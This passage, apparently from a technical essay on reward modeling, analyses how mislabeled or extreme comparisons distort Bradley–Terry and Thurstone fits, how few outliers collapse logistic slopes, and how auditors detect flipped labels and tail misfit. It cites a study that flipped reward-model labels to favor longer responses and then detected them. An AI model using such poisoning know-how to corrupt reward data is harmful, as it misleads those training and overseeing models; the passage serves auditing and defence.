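| Feature gap of the reversed comparison | Leverage | θ, logistic | Probability, logistic | θ, normal | Probability, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 1.66 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 1.45 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
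| 5 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

The normal fit loses most of its slope by a feature gap of 10. The logistic fit loses it more slowly, but by a gap of 30 it has almost as little slope left as the normal fit. At $D = 68$, $\theta = 0$ solves both equations. Beyond that gap, $\theta$ turns slightly negative under either link, and the model reverses its ranking of every ordinary pair. At $D = 200$ the logistic $\theta$ is about −0.008. The predicted probabilities for ordinary comparisons barely differ from one half, but the share that the model orders correctly has dropped from 84% to 16%.

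Standard diagnostics can miss this damage. With $D = 10$, the usual standard error of $\theta$ falls from 0.27 to 0.23 under the logistic link and from 0.15 to 0.13 under the normal, so the corrupted estimate looks more precise than the original. Regression software tends to report a weighted leverage, which multiplies each comparison's contribution by its expected curvature. After the refit, the weighted leverage of the reversed comparison is 0.00015 under the logistic link and 0.013 under the normal. Both values are below the rule-of-thumb cutoff of 0.020, although the unweighted leverage, 0.50, is 25 times that cutoff.

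### How accurate the influence function is

The influence function is a straight-line approximation, so it can be inaccurate when an extreme comparison moves the fit a long way. In the example with $D = 10$, it predicts that $\theta$ will fall by 0.74 under the logistic link, and the true fall is 0.61. Under the normal link, it predicts a fall of 2.28, which would make $\theta$ strongly negative, but the true fall is only 0.67. As $\theta$ falls, the reversed comparison becomes less surprising and its weight under the normal link drops, which the straight-line approximation does not account for.

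A one-step Newton approximation accounts for this by adding the new comparison's own curvature to the information matrix:

$$\text{shift} \approx \frac{H^{-1} d_*\, w(\Delta_*)}{1 + c(\Delta_*)\, d_*^{\top} H^{-1} d_*}.$$

This predicts a fall of 0.70 under the normal link, which is close to the actual value. It changes nothing under the logistic link, because the curvature of a very surprising comparison is nearly zero there.

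An auditor usually faces the opposite task of removing a bad comparison that has already distorted the fit. Under the normal link, the influence function evaluated at the distorted fit predicts that removing the reversed comparison will raise $\theta$ by 0.23, about a third of the true 0.67. The corresponding Newton correction for removal predicts 0.59. Under the logistic link, both methods predict 0.52, against a true rise of 0.61. It is safest to use the approximation to shortlist comparisons and then refit without them.

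For a large reward model, $d$ becomes the derivative of the gap with respect to all trainable parameters, and the information matrix is too large to invert exactly. Min and colleagues approximated the inverse and compressed each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on 15,000 comparisons, after flipping 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses. They then ranked the comparisons by estimated effect on the loss on a separate set of trusted comparisons. A randomly chosen flipped comparison ranked as more harmful than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for methods based on distance or on the model's uncertainty.

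Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original, unflipped dataset. Of the 100 comparisons ranked most harmful, human annotators judged 47 to be mislabeled, 38 to be correct and 15 to be ties. They judged 13 to be mislabeled in a random sample of 100. The ranking is therefore a good way to decide which labels to recheck, but a high influence score does not prove an error. The result also depends on the trusted comparisons, and taking these from a different dataset lowered the 80% figure to 62%.

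### What a few outliers can do to every slope

The worked example ended with $\theta$ near zero, which is typical. *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proves two theorems about adding arbitrary outliers to a dataset. The theorems hold for any symmetric noise distribution with a strictly increasing distribution function, so they cover both the logistic and normal links. They assume that no setting of the model can order all the original data correctly, because otherwise the estimate is infinite even without outliers.

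One theorem states that a given number of added outliers cannot push the estimate beyond some finite limit, wherever the outliers lie. The proof compares the fit with a model whose parameters are all zero. That model gives every label probability 1/2, so with $n$ original observations and $m$ outliers its total loss is $(n+m)\log 2$, and the best fit cannot do worse. But whichever direction the parameter vector points in, it predicts the wrong label for at least one original observation. If the vector were long enough, the loss from that observation alone would exceed $(n+m)\log 2$, so the vector could not be the best fit.

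In the worked example, the fitted $\theta$ cannot exceed about 4.4, whatever the added comparison looks like. With that comparison included, the loss at $\theta = 0$ is $101 \times 0.693 = 70.0$, and the loss at the fitted $\theta$ cannot be higher. Sixteen of the original labels contradict a positive $\theta$, and each adds at least $\theta$ to the loss under the logistic link, so $\theta$ is at most $70/16$. In ordinary least-squares regression, by contrast, a single outlier can make the estimate arbitrarily large.

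The other theorem shows that in a model with $p$ parameters, one of them an intercept, $2(p-1)$ well-placed outliers can bring all the slopes arbitrarily close to zero. The construction places two outliers far out along each feature axis, one with each label. Any slope vector of appreciable length then gives at least one of these labels such a low probability that it alone adds more than $(n+m)\log 2$ to the loss, unless the intercept shifts the dividing line close to all the outliers. In that case, the original observations lie far to one side of the line, and one of their labels adds too much to the loss. The fitted slopes must therefore be tiny.

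Comparison models usually have no intercept, because swapping the two options must reverse the prediction. The argument then holds without exception and needs two outliers per feature. With 10 features and 100,000 comparisons, adding 20 outliers, or 0.02% of the data, will drive the estimated coefficients toward zero if the outliers are extreme enough. Croux and colleagues point out that this collapse is harder to notice than an exploding estimate, because the standard errors do not explode.

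Croux and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a classic dataset of 39 observations, which records whether blood vessels in the skin of the fingers constricted after a person breathed in, and the volume and rate of the breath. Logistic regression on the logarithms of volume and rate gives slopes of 5.22 and 4.63. They added one observation, labeled as a constriction, and moved it along the line where the two logarithms are equal. When both were very large, the label agreed with the model and the slopes hardly changed. When both were very negative, the label contradicted the model, the slopes collapsed toward zero, and the share of correctly classified observations could fall close to 50%. A high-leverage observation therefore harms the fit only if its label contradicts the trend.

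They also simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 observations with logistic noise, two features with a variance of 10, and true slopes of 0.141. They then added 11 observations with a feature variance of 100 and reversed labels to each dataset. The average logistic slopes dropped to about 0.023 and 0.025, a loss of more than 80%, even though the logistic link was correct for the original data. Accuracy on the original observations fell only from 63.8% to 59.4%, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the model had lost most of its reward scale.

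### Models with one score per item

Features cannot be extreme when each item has its own free score, as in chess ratings or language model leaderboards. The feature difference then has a 1 for the item labeled better, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere, so its length is always $\sqrt{2}$. The influence of a mislabeled comparison therefore depends on the gradient weight and the amount of other data on the two items.

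Suppose an item has won half of 20 comparisons against well-measured items of equal reward, and a judge then records a loss to a well-measured item 4 normal units below it. On the matched scale, the influence function predicts that the item's score falls by $1.70/14.5 = 0.12$ under the logistic link and by $4.23/12.7 = 0.33$ under the normal link. With two earlier comparisons instead of 20, the predicted falls would be ten times as large, so one mislabeled comparison can still greatly change the score of an item with few comparisons, even though its features are not unusual.

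When scores are close, a small shift in the fit can change the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two language models. Removing two votes from a Bradley–Terry fit changed which model ranked first. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the top model.

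These are worst-case removals. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77% of trials. The worst-case result shows that the top two models were nearly tied, but it does not establish that the two votes were errors. It also shows that a logistic link cannot make a close ranking stable, even though it caps the weight of each vote.

Their method ranks votes by influence, removes the most influential ones and refits the model, which takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. The refit confirms every reported change, though the search may miss some fragile rankings. The influence formula in their appendix contains an extra factor of $P(1-P)$, which does not follow from the logistic loss. That factor is close to zero for one-sided pairs, so using the formula as printed would understate the influence of the most surprising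 votes.

A model that fits a free score to each item cannot score an item that nobody has compared. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* that models which do generalize may not raise A's score and lower B's when A is labeled better than B, as one would expect. For example, if the reward is $\theta x$, with $x = 1$ for A and $x = 3$ for B, a label in favor of A lowers $\theta$, so both rewards fall. B's reward falls three times as far, so the gap still moves in the labeled direction. A mislabeled comparison in a reward model can therefore lower the reward of the response it favors, along with the rewards of other responses that share its features.

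### How far a Gaussian prior limits the damage

A Gaussian prior on the parameters adds $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/(2\tau^2)$ to the loss, where $\tau^2$ is the prior variance. This penalty contributes a curvature of $1/\tau^2$ in every direction. Let $J$ be the penalized loss before the new comparison and $\theta_0$ its minimum, where the gradient is zero. At the new minimum $\theta_1$, the gradient of $J$ must exactly balance the push from the added comparison, so it equals $w(\Delta_1)\,d_*$, where $\Delta_1$ is that comparison's gap after the refit. Because the curvature of $J$ is at least $1/\tau^2$ everywhere, moving from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ changes the gradient by at least the distance moved divided by $\tau^2$. Therefore

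$$\lVert\theta_1 - \theta_0\rVert \;\le\; \tau^2\, w(\Delta_1)\,\lVert d_*\rVert.$$

With free scores and the logistic link, the weight is at most 1 and the feature difference has length $\sqrt{2}$, so one added comparison moves the vector of scores by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\tau^2$. This bound does not depend on the number of items or on how surprising the label is.

The normal link has no such cap on the weight. Adding a comparison can only increase its own gap, so its weight is no greater after the refit than before. But the bound still depends on how surprising the label was before the refit. For a gap of −4, the bound is 4.2 times $\sqrt{2}\,\tau^2$. This argument gives no single constant for the normal link, although a different argument might.

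Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, prove a general version of the logistic result, which they call Lipschitz-resilience. Their models let a judge report a number $r$ that expresses how strongly one item beats another, with probability proportional to $f(r)\,e^{r(\theta_A-\theta_B)}$. The function $f$ describes how judges compare two equally good items. If $r$ can only be −1 or 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma^2$ on each score, adding, removing or changing one comparison moves the score vector by at most

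$$4\sqrt{2}\; r_{\max}\,\sigma^2,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest report a judge can make. Changing $k$ comparisons moves it by at most $k$ times as much. The motivation was Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos and where misclicks are a concern.

In the paper's parametrization, the logistic gap is twice the difference in scores, so the argument above gives $2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma^2$ for the two-outcome case, half the published bound. Both bounds become useless as the prior variance grows, and without a prior there is no guarantee.

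The paper also includes a "Gaussian" model in which judges can report any real number. This model is not Lipschitz-resilient, because a single report can be arbitrarily large, but it is not Thurstone's model. The theorem covers the logistic link for two-outcome labels and does not address the normal link.

A prior helps much less when the reward is linear in features, because the bound on the shift in $\theta$ under the logistic link becomes $\tau^2 D$, which grows with the feature gap $D$. In the worked example with $D = 10$ and $\tau^2 = 1$, the bound is 10, but $\theta$ shifted by only 0.61 without any prior. A prior centered on zero also pulls in the same direction as the outlier, so it cannot restore slopes that a few bad labels have flattened. Limiting the range of the features addresses the cause more directly.

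### When a surprising label is real evidence

The normal link lets a surprising label move the fit a long way, which is appropriate if the noise is normal and every label is genuine. A reversal at a large gap is then strong evidence that the true gap is smaller than the fitted one, and discounting it throws away information.

The simulations give this reply some support. Hayashi and Eguchi find that ordinary likelihood fitting classifies best when the model is correct, and that robust alternatives do better when labels are contaminated. In the simulation by Croux and colleagues, a robust method that ignored high-leverage observations kept the slopes almost unbiased under contamination. On clean data, however, it nearly doubled their mean squared error, which is roughly the effect of discarding half the dataset. The error rose from 0.0055 to 0.0103 for one slope and from 0.0048 to 0.0094 for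 the other.

How much information is at stake depends on the gap. If the noise is normal and $\theta = 1$, the expected information about $\theta$ from one comparison with feature gap $D$ is

$$\frac{D^2\,\varphi(D)^2}{\Phi(D)\,\Phi(-D)}.$$

Under the normal link, the Fisher information that one comparison carries about the log of the reward scale is 0.44 at a gap of 1, 0.52 at 2, 0.13 at 3 and 0.0002 at 5. Ignoring comparisons at gaps of 2 or 3 would therefore discard a good deal of information. Ignoring those at a gap of 5 would lose almost nothing, because normal noise reverses only one in 3.5 million of them and the correct label is almost certain in advance. Even a very low rate of misclicks would produce far more reversals at that gap than normal noise.

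The reply also assumes that $\theta$ is uncertain enough for one label to change it. In the worked example, 100 other comparisons bear on $\theta$. After the reversed comparison with $D = 10$ is added, the normal fit predicts that 63 of those 100 favor the higher $x$, but 84 do. If the fitted model were true, a share that high would occur less than once in 50,000 datasets. The refit has therefore made the reversed label less improbable by making the ordinary labels very improbable. This discrepancy is evidence that the label is wrong, that the reward is not linear over so wide a range, or that the noise has heavier tails than the normal. One can test for heavier tails by checking predicted probabilities on one-sided pairs.

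## Checking predicted probabilities for one-sided comparisons

A reversal is a comparison whose label contradicts the model's ordering of the two options. On the matched scale, the logistic link predicts reversal rates of 3.2%, 0.60% and 0.11% at gaps of 2, 3 and 4, while the normal link predicts 2.3%, 0.13% and 0.003%. An auditor can count how often reversals occur at these gaps and see which link's predictions are closer to the observed rates.

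### Counting reversals by gap

The auditor should count reversals in held-out comparisons, because the rewards have adjusted to the training labels and reversals are too rare in the training data. The auditor fits both links to the same training data, sorts the held-out comparisons into bins by the size of one model's predicted gap, and counts the reversals in each bin. Each link's expected count for a bin is the sum of its predicted reversal probabilities for the comparisons in that bin.

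Multiplying the number of comparisons by the chance of a reversal at the middle of the bin is quicker but gives too low a figure, because both curves are steeper at the end with smaller gaps. For 1,000 gaps spread evenly between 2.5 and 3.5, this shortcut gives 1.35 predicted reversals for the normal link and 6.0 for the logistic. The correct figures are 1.9 and 6.8.

If 1,000 held-out comparisons all have a gap of 3, the logistic link predicts 6.0 reversals and the normal link predicts 1.35. A reasonable rule is to favor the logistic link if there are four or more reversals. This rule picks the wrong link about 5% of the time if the normal curve is right and 15% of the time if the logistic curve is right. Bringing both error rates to 5% or below takes about 1,750 comparisons. At a gap of 2, it takes about 3,200 because the predictions are closer together, and at a gap of 4, about 4,300 because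 both links predict very few reversals. Gaps near 3 are therefore the most useful, but they may be scarce. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, only 1.2% of comparisons have an absolute gap between 2.5 and 3.5, so finding 1,750 of them would take nearly 150,000 held-out comparisons.

Accuracy can't replace this count because it depends only on which option has the higher reward. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (Gündüz and Fokoué, 2015) points out that a logistic fit and a normal fit classify each case the same way when their coefficients differ only by a constant factor. In the paper's fits to a diabetes dataset, most of the normal coefficients were about 0.6 times the logistic ones.

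The average held-out loss does respond to the tail, but a few labels can determine the result. One reversed label at a gap of 4 adds 3.55 more loss under the normal link than under the logistic, while a correct label at a gap of 3 adds 0.0047 less. A single reversal therefore cancels the normal link's advantage on about 760 correct labels, so it's worth checking the individual comparisons behind any difference in average loss.

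Capping the loss removes this sensitivity, but it also removes most of the information about the tail. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that under certain conditions the probabilities from a logistic reward model approach the true ones as the data grow. They measure the error with a capped log ratio because the average of the uncapped ratio can diverge. Their theorem therefore guarantees little about near-certain predictions.

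### Why rescaling the rewards does not repair the tail

Temperature scaling is a common remedy for overconfident probabilities. It divides every reward gap by one constant, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out comparisons. This works when all the gaps are too large by the same factor, but it cannot change the shape of the curve that maps gaps to probabilities.

Suppose judges follow the logistic curve exactly, but a developer's model uses the normal curve. The developer would have to multiply the gap by 1.02 at a gap of 1, by 0.93 at 2, by 0.84 at 3 and by 0.77 at 4 to match the judges' reversal rate. Applying 0.84 everywhere corrects the predictions at a gap of 3, but at a gap of 1 the model then predicts 20% reversals, while judges reverse only 15%. Most datasets contain far more close comparisons than one-sided ones, so a single fitted constant will usually stay near 1 and leave the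 model overconfident about one-sided comparisons.

To diagnose the problem, the auditor can work out the multiplier each bin needs. If it is about the same in every bin, the reward scale is wrong and temperature scaling will fix it. If it rises or falls steadily as the gap grows, the link has the wrong shape for these data.

Saturation also causes trouble when someone converts an observed probability back into a gap. The gap is $\Delta = F^{-1}(P)$, so

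$$\frac{d\Delta}{dP} = \frac{1}{F'(\Delta)}.$$

At a reward gap of 3, a small error in the predicted probability produces an error in the implied gap that is about 226 times as large under the normal link and 98 times as large under the logistic link on the matched scale. If the true chance of a reversal is 0.1 percentage points higher than predicted, the implied gap falls from 3 to 2.83 under the normal link and to 2.91 under the logistic link.

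That comparison holds the gap fixed. When the observed share is fixed instead, the order switches and the logistic gap is less certain. If judges reverse one of 1,000 comparisons of the same pair, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of reversal runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. This corresponds to a gap between 2.5 and 4.1 under the normal link and between 3.0 and 6.2 under the logistic. The normal interval is narrower partly because that link assumes a thin tail, so its width doesn't mean the gap was measured more precisely.

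### How well statistical tests tell the links apart

The usual likelihood ratio test does not apply to the logistic and normal models because, as *Statistical Comparison of Non-Nested Probabilistic Discrete Choice Models* explains, neither is a special case of the other. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, describes two tests that Chambers and Cox developed in 1967 to get around this. They took the logistic model as the null hypothesis and looked for the test with the most power against the normal model, then swapped the two models to build the second test. In their simulations, both tests needed fairly large samples to have appreciable power.

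Chen and Tsurumi (2010) tested five criteria for ranking the two models. None worked well when the two outcomes were about equally common. When one outcome dominated, only the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the deviance information criterion worked, and they needed at least 1,000 observations. In preference data the order of the two options is arbitrary, so the raw split between outcomes means little. But ranking the models on preference data probably still requires many one-sided pairs.

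Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, placed both links in one family. In this family, two players score points at random at different rates, and the first to reach $r$ points wins. If $r$ is 1, the winning probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model. As $r$ grows, they approach Thurstone's model. Stern returned to the subject in *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992). clp, a contributor to a statistics question-and-answer site, quotes the chess statistician Glickman's summary of the result, which is that the choice of model makes virtually no difference for paired comparison data. Hamilton and colleagues make a similar remark, citing the same article along with Chambers and Cox.

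This is good evidence that the choice of link rarely matters for ranking sports teams or players of similar strength. It is weaker evidence about pairs at a gap of 3 or more, because even a large difference between the links produces only a few extra reversals there.

In *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models*, Koenker and Yoon (2006) replaced the choice between two links with a parameter estimated from the data. They gave the noise a Student-t distribution, whose degrees of freedom, ν, determine how heavy its tails are. Setting ν to 1 gives the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, and raising ν without limit gives the normal. For each ν, they fitted all the other parameters and recorded the highest log-likelihood, producing a curve called the profile likelihood. A 95% confidence interval contains every ν for which this log-likelihood is at most 1.92 below its peak.

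They illustrated this with data on whether factory workers quit within six months, where the outcomes were simulated for a class exercise. The best-fitting ν was 0.43, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.93. The Cauchy model's log-likelihood was 5.9 higher than the normal model's, while the logistic model's was only 1.0 higher. The data gave clear evidence of very heavy tails but hardly distinguished the logistic link from the normal.

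Koenker and Yoon suggest at least 500 observations as a rule of thumb, but that is too few for choosing between the logistic and normal links. The logistic distribution has the same kurtosis, a common measure of tail weight, as a Student-t with ν = 9 degrees of freedom, and they report that a Student-t with ν above about 6 is hard to distinguish from the normal. With 500 simulated observations, their test distinguished ν = 2 from ν = 6 only about half the time, and with 1,000 about 80% of the time. The simulation was also unusually favorable, since nearly a third of the gaps were larger than 5.

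They then measured how far the fitted probabilities were from the true ones. The table gives the mean error and the largest error for 500 observations, averaged over 500 simulated datasets.

| True ν | Mean error, normal link | Mean error, Cauchy link | Largest error, normal link | Largest error, Cauchy link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.016 | 0.186 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.171 | 0.107 |
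| 6 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.136 | 0.167 |

A few extreme reversals probably flattened the whole normal curve, causing errors above 0.1 for closer pairs. Errors this large are too large to come from the far tails, where the true probabilities are all close to 0 or 1. The Cauchy link did worse than the normal at ν = 6, so a very heavy-tailed link is not a safe default either. Estimating ν from the data kept the average largest error at 0.07 or below in all three cases.

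### Upsets in chess

Chess ratings offer millions of comparisons, many of them one-sided. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, based the rating system on the normal curve but thought the logistic might describe large deviations better. Tournament samples differ in size, so the measurements differ in precision, and mixing normal errors of different spreads gives heavier tails than a single normal curve. Plus' *Deciding who's top* states that weaker players win more often than Elo's normal model predicted, and gives this as the reason for the move to the logistic curve.

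Elo regarded the choice between the logistic and normal curves as open and described an experiment to settle it. It uses four players, each rated 200 points below the one before. Both curves give a player an expected score of 0.76 against the next one down, so matches between neighbors put the curves on a common scale. The first and last players, who are 600 rating points apart, or 2.1 normal units, then play each other. Over 100 games, the two predicted scores differ by 1.4 points, about the size of the chance variation. Over 1,000 games, they differ by 13.6 points, against chance variation of 4.1. Elo judged that there were too few reliable results between such unequal players for a definitive test.

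*The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) compares predicted and actual scores in 1.54 million games played under the world chess federation, FIDE. Favorites scored less than predicted at most rating gaps. Shrinking every rating difference by a sixth, which is equivalent to temperature scaling, brought the predictions into line with the results.

The prediction curve that Sonas calls logistic gives the favorite 92% at a difference of 400 points, which matches Elo's normal table (0.923) rather than the logistic one (0.909). clp notes that FIDE's 2022 regulations still use the original tables. After the one-sixth reduction, the normal curve predicts a score of 98.0% at 700 points and 99.6% at 900, while the logistic predicts 96.6% and 98.7%. Sonas found that favorites typically scored between 98% and 100% over this range, closer to the normal curve. Few games were this one-sided, only 53 at exactly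 700 points, so the result is suggestive at best. It does show that the excess of upsets in the raw ratings is not by itself evidence for a logistic tail.

Later data point to errors in the ratings. In *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* (2020), Sonas found that players rated in the 1900s scored 86.6% in 22,150 games against players rated in the 1400s. For a difference of 500 points, Elo's tables give 96.1% under the normal curve and 94.7% under the logistic, both much too high. Against opponents about 200 points weaker, players in the 1900s scored 68.3%, while the system predicted 74.4%. The two curves agree at that difference, so the shape of the tail cannot explain the shortfall. Shrinking the rating differences by about a third accounts for both results under either curve, and Sonas attributes the errors to ratings that are too spread out.

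In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg compared the logistic prediction with about 2.1 million games between people rated 2,000 or higher. The underdogs again did better than predicted. At a rating difference of 417 points, the effect was large enough to cancel the favorite's advantage from moving first. In nearly 100,000 games between chess programs, the favorites did better than predicted. Berg fitted a straight line to the errors, which cannot distinguish a curve with the wrong tail shape from one with the wrong scale.

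Elo also warned that ratings calculated from one curve cannot fairly test that curve against another, because the calculation has already fitted them to it. Chess scores count a draw as half a win, so they are not quite probabilities of winning. The chess evidence therefore does not show that weaker players win more often than a correctly scaled normal curve would predict.

### Finding the cause of reversals at large gaps

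An excess of reversals at a gap of 3 can have several causes. Suppose judges follow the normal curve but slips reverse a share ε of the labels. If the chance of a reversal without slips is $q$, the observed chance is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q.$$

As the gap grows, $q$ approaches zero and the reversal rate levels off at ε. With a flip rate of 0.5%, the normal curve gives 6.3 reversals per 1,000 comparisons at a gap of 3, almost the same as a logistic curve with no flips, so a single bin cannot identify the link. The auditor needs several bins, extending as far into the tail as the data allow.

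The next table adds a case with heavy-tailed noise from a Student-t distribution that has ν = 3 and the same slope at zero as the normal curve.

| Gap | Normal | Logistic | Normal with 0.5% flips | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.60% | 0.63% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.11% | 0.50% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.020% | 0.50% | 0.61% |
| 6 | 0.0000001% | 0.0037% | 0.50% | 0.37% |

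With random flips, the rate at which the lower-reward response is preferred levels off above zero as the reward gap grows, while with heavy-tailed noise it keeps falling slowly. The two patterns are easy to confuse between gaps of 5 and 6, where telling 0.61% from 0.37% takes thousands of comparisons in each bin. A lapse term suits a rate that levels off, and a heavy-tailed link suits one that falls slowly.

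Heavy tails can arise even if every judge has normal noise, for the reason Elo gave. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2/3 for half the judges and 2 for the other half. At a gap of 0.5, the group reverses 31% of comparisons, as a single normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.03 would predict. At a gap of 3, the group reverses 3.3%, about 18 times what that curve predicts, and nearly all of these reversals come from the noisier judges. A threefold difference in noise between judges is realistic, since Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reports a sixfold range across people in how sharply their choices responded to the true difference in a perceptual task. Counting reversals separately for each judge would reveal such a mixture.

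Errors in the reward model might make the reversal rate fall, level off or even rise as the predicted gap grows, depending on where the model is wrong. A few misordered pairs can cause most of the reversals at large gaps. Suppose the model misorders 1% of the pairs with a predicted gap of 3, and 80% of judges would disagree with it on those pairs. If the other pairs follow the normal curve, the overall reversal rate is 0.93%, and 86% of the reversals come from the model's errors.

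Repeated annotation is the most direct way to find these errors. The auditor takes the reversed pairs at large gaps and asks, say, ten new judges about each, without showing them the original label or the model's rewards. Almost all the new labels will agree with the model if the original label was a slip, and most will contradict it if the model is wrong. The auditor also includes some pairs whose original label agreed with the model. This keeps the judges from guessing that every pair is a suspected error, and it also finds cases where the model and the label are both wrong.

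New judges are less useful for separating slips from heavy-tailed noise, because in both cases most of them will agree with the model. Asking the original judge again can help, since a person who misclicked will usually correct the label, while a person with an unusual taste will usually repeat it. If the noise varies independently each time a person judges, it can be distinguished from slips only by the shape of the reversal curve.

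Label errors are common enough to affect this check. Min and colleagues found an error rate of 13% in a random sample. Many of those errors may involve close pairs, so that figure does not estimate the floor on label errors at large gaps. But even a floor of 0.5% is enough to obscure the difference between the logistic and normal links at a reward gap of 3.

Inattention is harder to detect because it can affect every judge in the same way. Xing models the log odds of a choice as $\eta + \beta\Delta^*$, where $\Delta^*$ is the reward gap a judge would perceive after careful thought, $\beta$ measures attention, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats. Suppose a fluent answer contains a subtle factual error that makes it much worse than its rival. If judges do not notice the error, $\beta$ is near zero and their votes split almost evenly. If a reward model has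 somehow learned the true gap, many of these votes look like reversals. Ten more hurried judges would also split almost evenly or, if the default favors the fluent answer, mostly choose it over the answer the model correctly prefers.

Xing proves that choice probabilities alone cannot, in general, separate reward, attention and defaults. The labels on a pair depend on the product of attention β and the reward gap $\Delta^*$, so a large gap that judges barely notice can produce the same label probabilities as a small gap that they see clearly. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove this ambiguity. Even when attention is known, the number of labels needed to tell which of two options is better is proportional to $1/(\beta\Delta^*)^2$, so halving attention quadruples the number.

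Uneven attention can also make the reward model wrong even when the majority label for every pair is correct. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C, but judges notice the difference between B and C ten times as sharply as that between A and C. B's strong win over C raises its fitted reward, while A's weak win over C does little for A, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, Xing found cycles in the log odds that were too large to be sampling noise and that no single set of scores can reproduce. Changing the link would not fix this kind of misfit if each option still had one score, unless the new link happened to transform the log odds in just the right way.

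To test for inattention, the auditor has to change how people judge, for example by giving a new group of judges more time or a list of facts to check, or by choosing judges with relevant expertise. The auditor can then compare their votes with the original ones on the same pairs. If the share preferring one option moves from near 50% to 90%, the original judges missed a real difference. Response times are easier to collect and can also help. In the perceptual task that Xing analyzed, they carried information about the size of the gap that single labels did not.

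## Keeping the reward scale under control

The training procedure can also cause overconfident predictions on one-sided pairs. The final reward scale can depend on how long the developer trains and on any penalty in the loss, and may be a poor measure of how consistently judges choose.

### Data with no finite best scale

Statisticians call comparison data separable when some setting of the model orders every training comparison correctly, so that every reward gap is positive. Doubling all the rewards then doubles every gap, which makes every recorded label more probable and lowers the loss. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, and the loss approaches zero without reaching it at any finite scale.

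This argument needs only a link that keeps rising toward 1, so it holds for both the logistic and the normal link. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove a stronger result whose assumptions cover both losses. Take a parameter vector $\theta_*$ that orders all the comparisons correctly. In a linear model, comparison $i$ pushes the parameters by $w(\Delta_i)\,d_i$, and the total push satisfies

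$$\theta_* \cdot \sum_i w(\Delta_i)\, d_i = \sum_i w(\Delta_i)\,(\theta_* \cdot d_i) > 0,$$

because every weight and every $\theta_* \cdot d_i$ is positive. The pushes can never cancel, so gradient descent has no finite point at which to settle.

In a model with one free score per item, a chess player who has won every recorded game has no finite best rating. With a flexible model, the training data can be separable even when the labels are noisy. If a linear model has at least as many parameters as comparisons, and the feature differences are linearly independent, it can solve $\theta \cdot d_i = 1$ for every comparison, whatever the labels are. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case with labels drawn at random from a logistic model. No parameter setting could predict all of these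 labels in advance, yet the training data are separable with probability 1. A reward model built on a language model has billions of parameters and may be trained on only tens of thousands of comparisons, so it too can end up fitting every training label if it is trained for long enough.

### How fast a gap grows

Take a single correctly ordered comparison whose gap is itself the parameter, and use gradient descent with a step size of 1. Each step adds the gradient weight to the gap, which is close to following the differential equation

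$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = w(\Delta),$$

where $t$ counts the steps. The logistic weight is about $e^{-\Delta}$ at large gaps, so $e^{\Delta}\,d\Delta = dt$. Integrating gives $e^{\Delta} \approx t$, or

$$\Delta \approx \log t.$$

The normal weight is about $\varphi(\Delta)$, so $\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{\Delta^2/2}\,d\Delta = dt$. The integral of $e^{u^2/2}$ up to a large $\Delta$ is about $e^{\Delta^2/2}/\Delta$, and therefore

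$$t \approx \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{\Delta^2/2}}{\Delta}, \qquad \frac{\Delta^2}{2} \approx \log t + \log\Delta - 0.92.$$

For large $t$, the $\log t$ term dominates the right side, so $\Delta \approx \sqrt{2\log t}$. The next table shows the numerical solution of the differential equation from a starting gap of zero.

| Steps | Gap, logistic | Same, matched scale | Gap, normal | Reversal chance, logistic | Reversal chance, normal |
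|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.0% | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 0.01% | 0.0005% |
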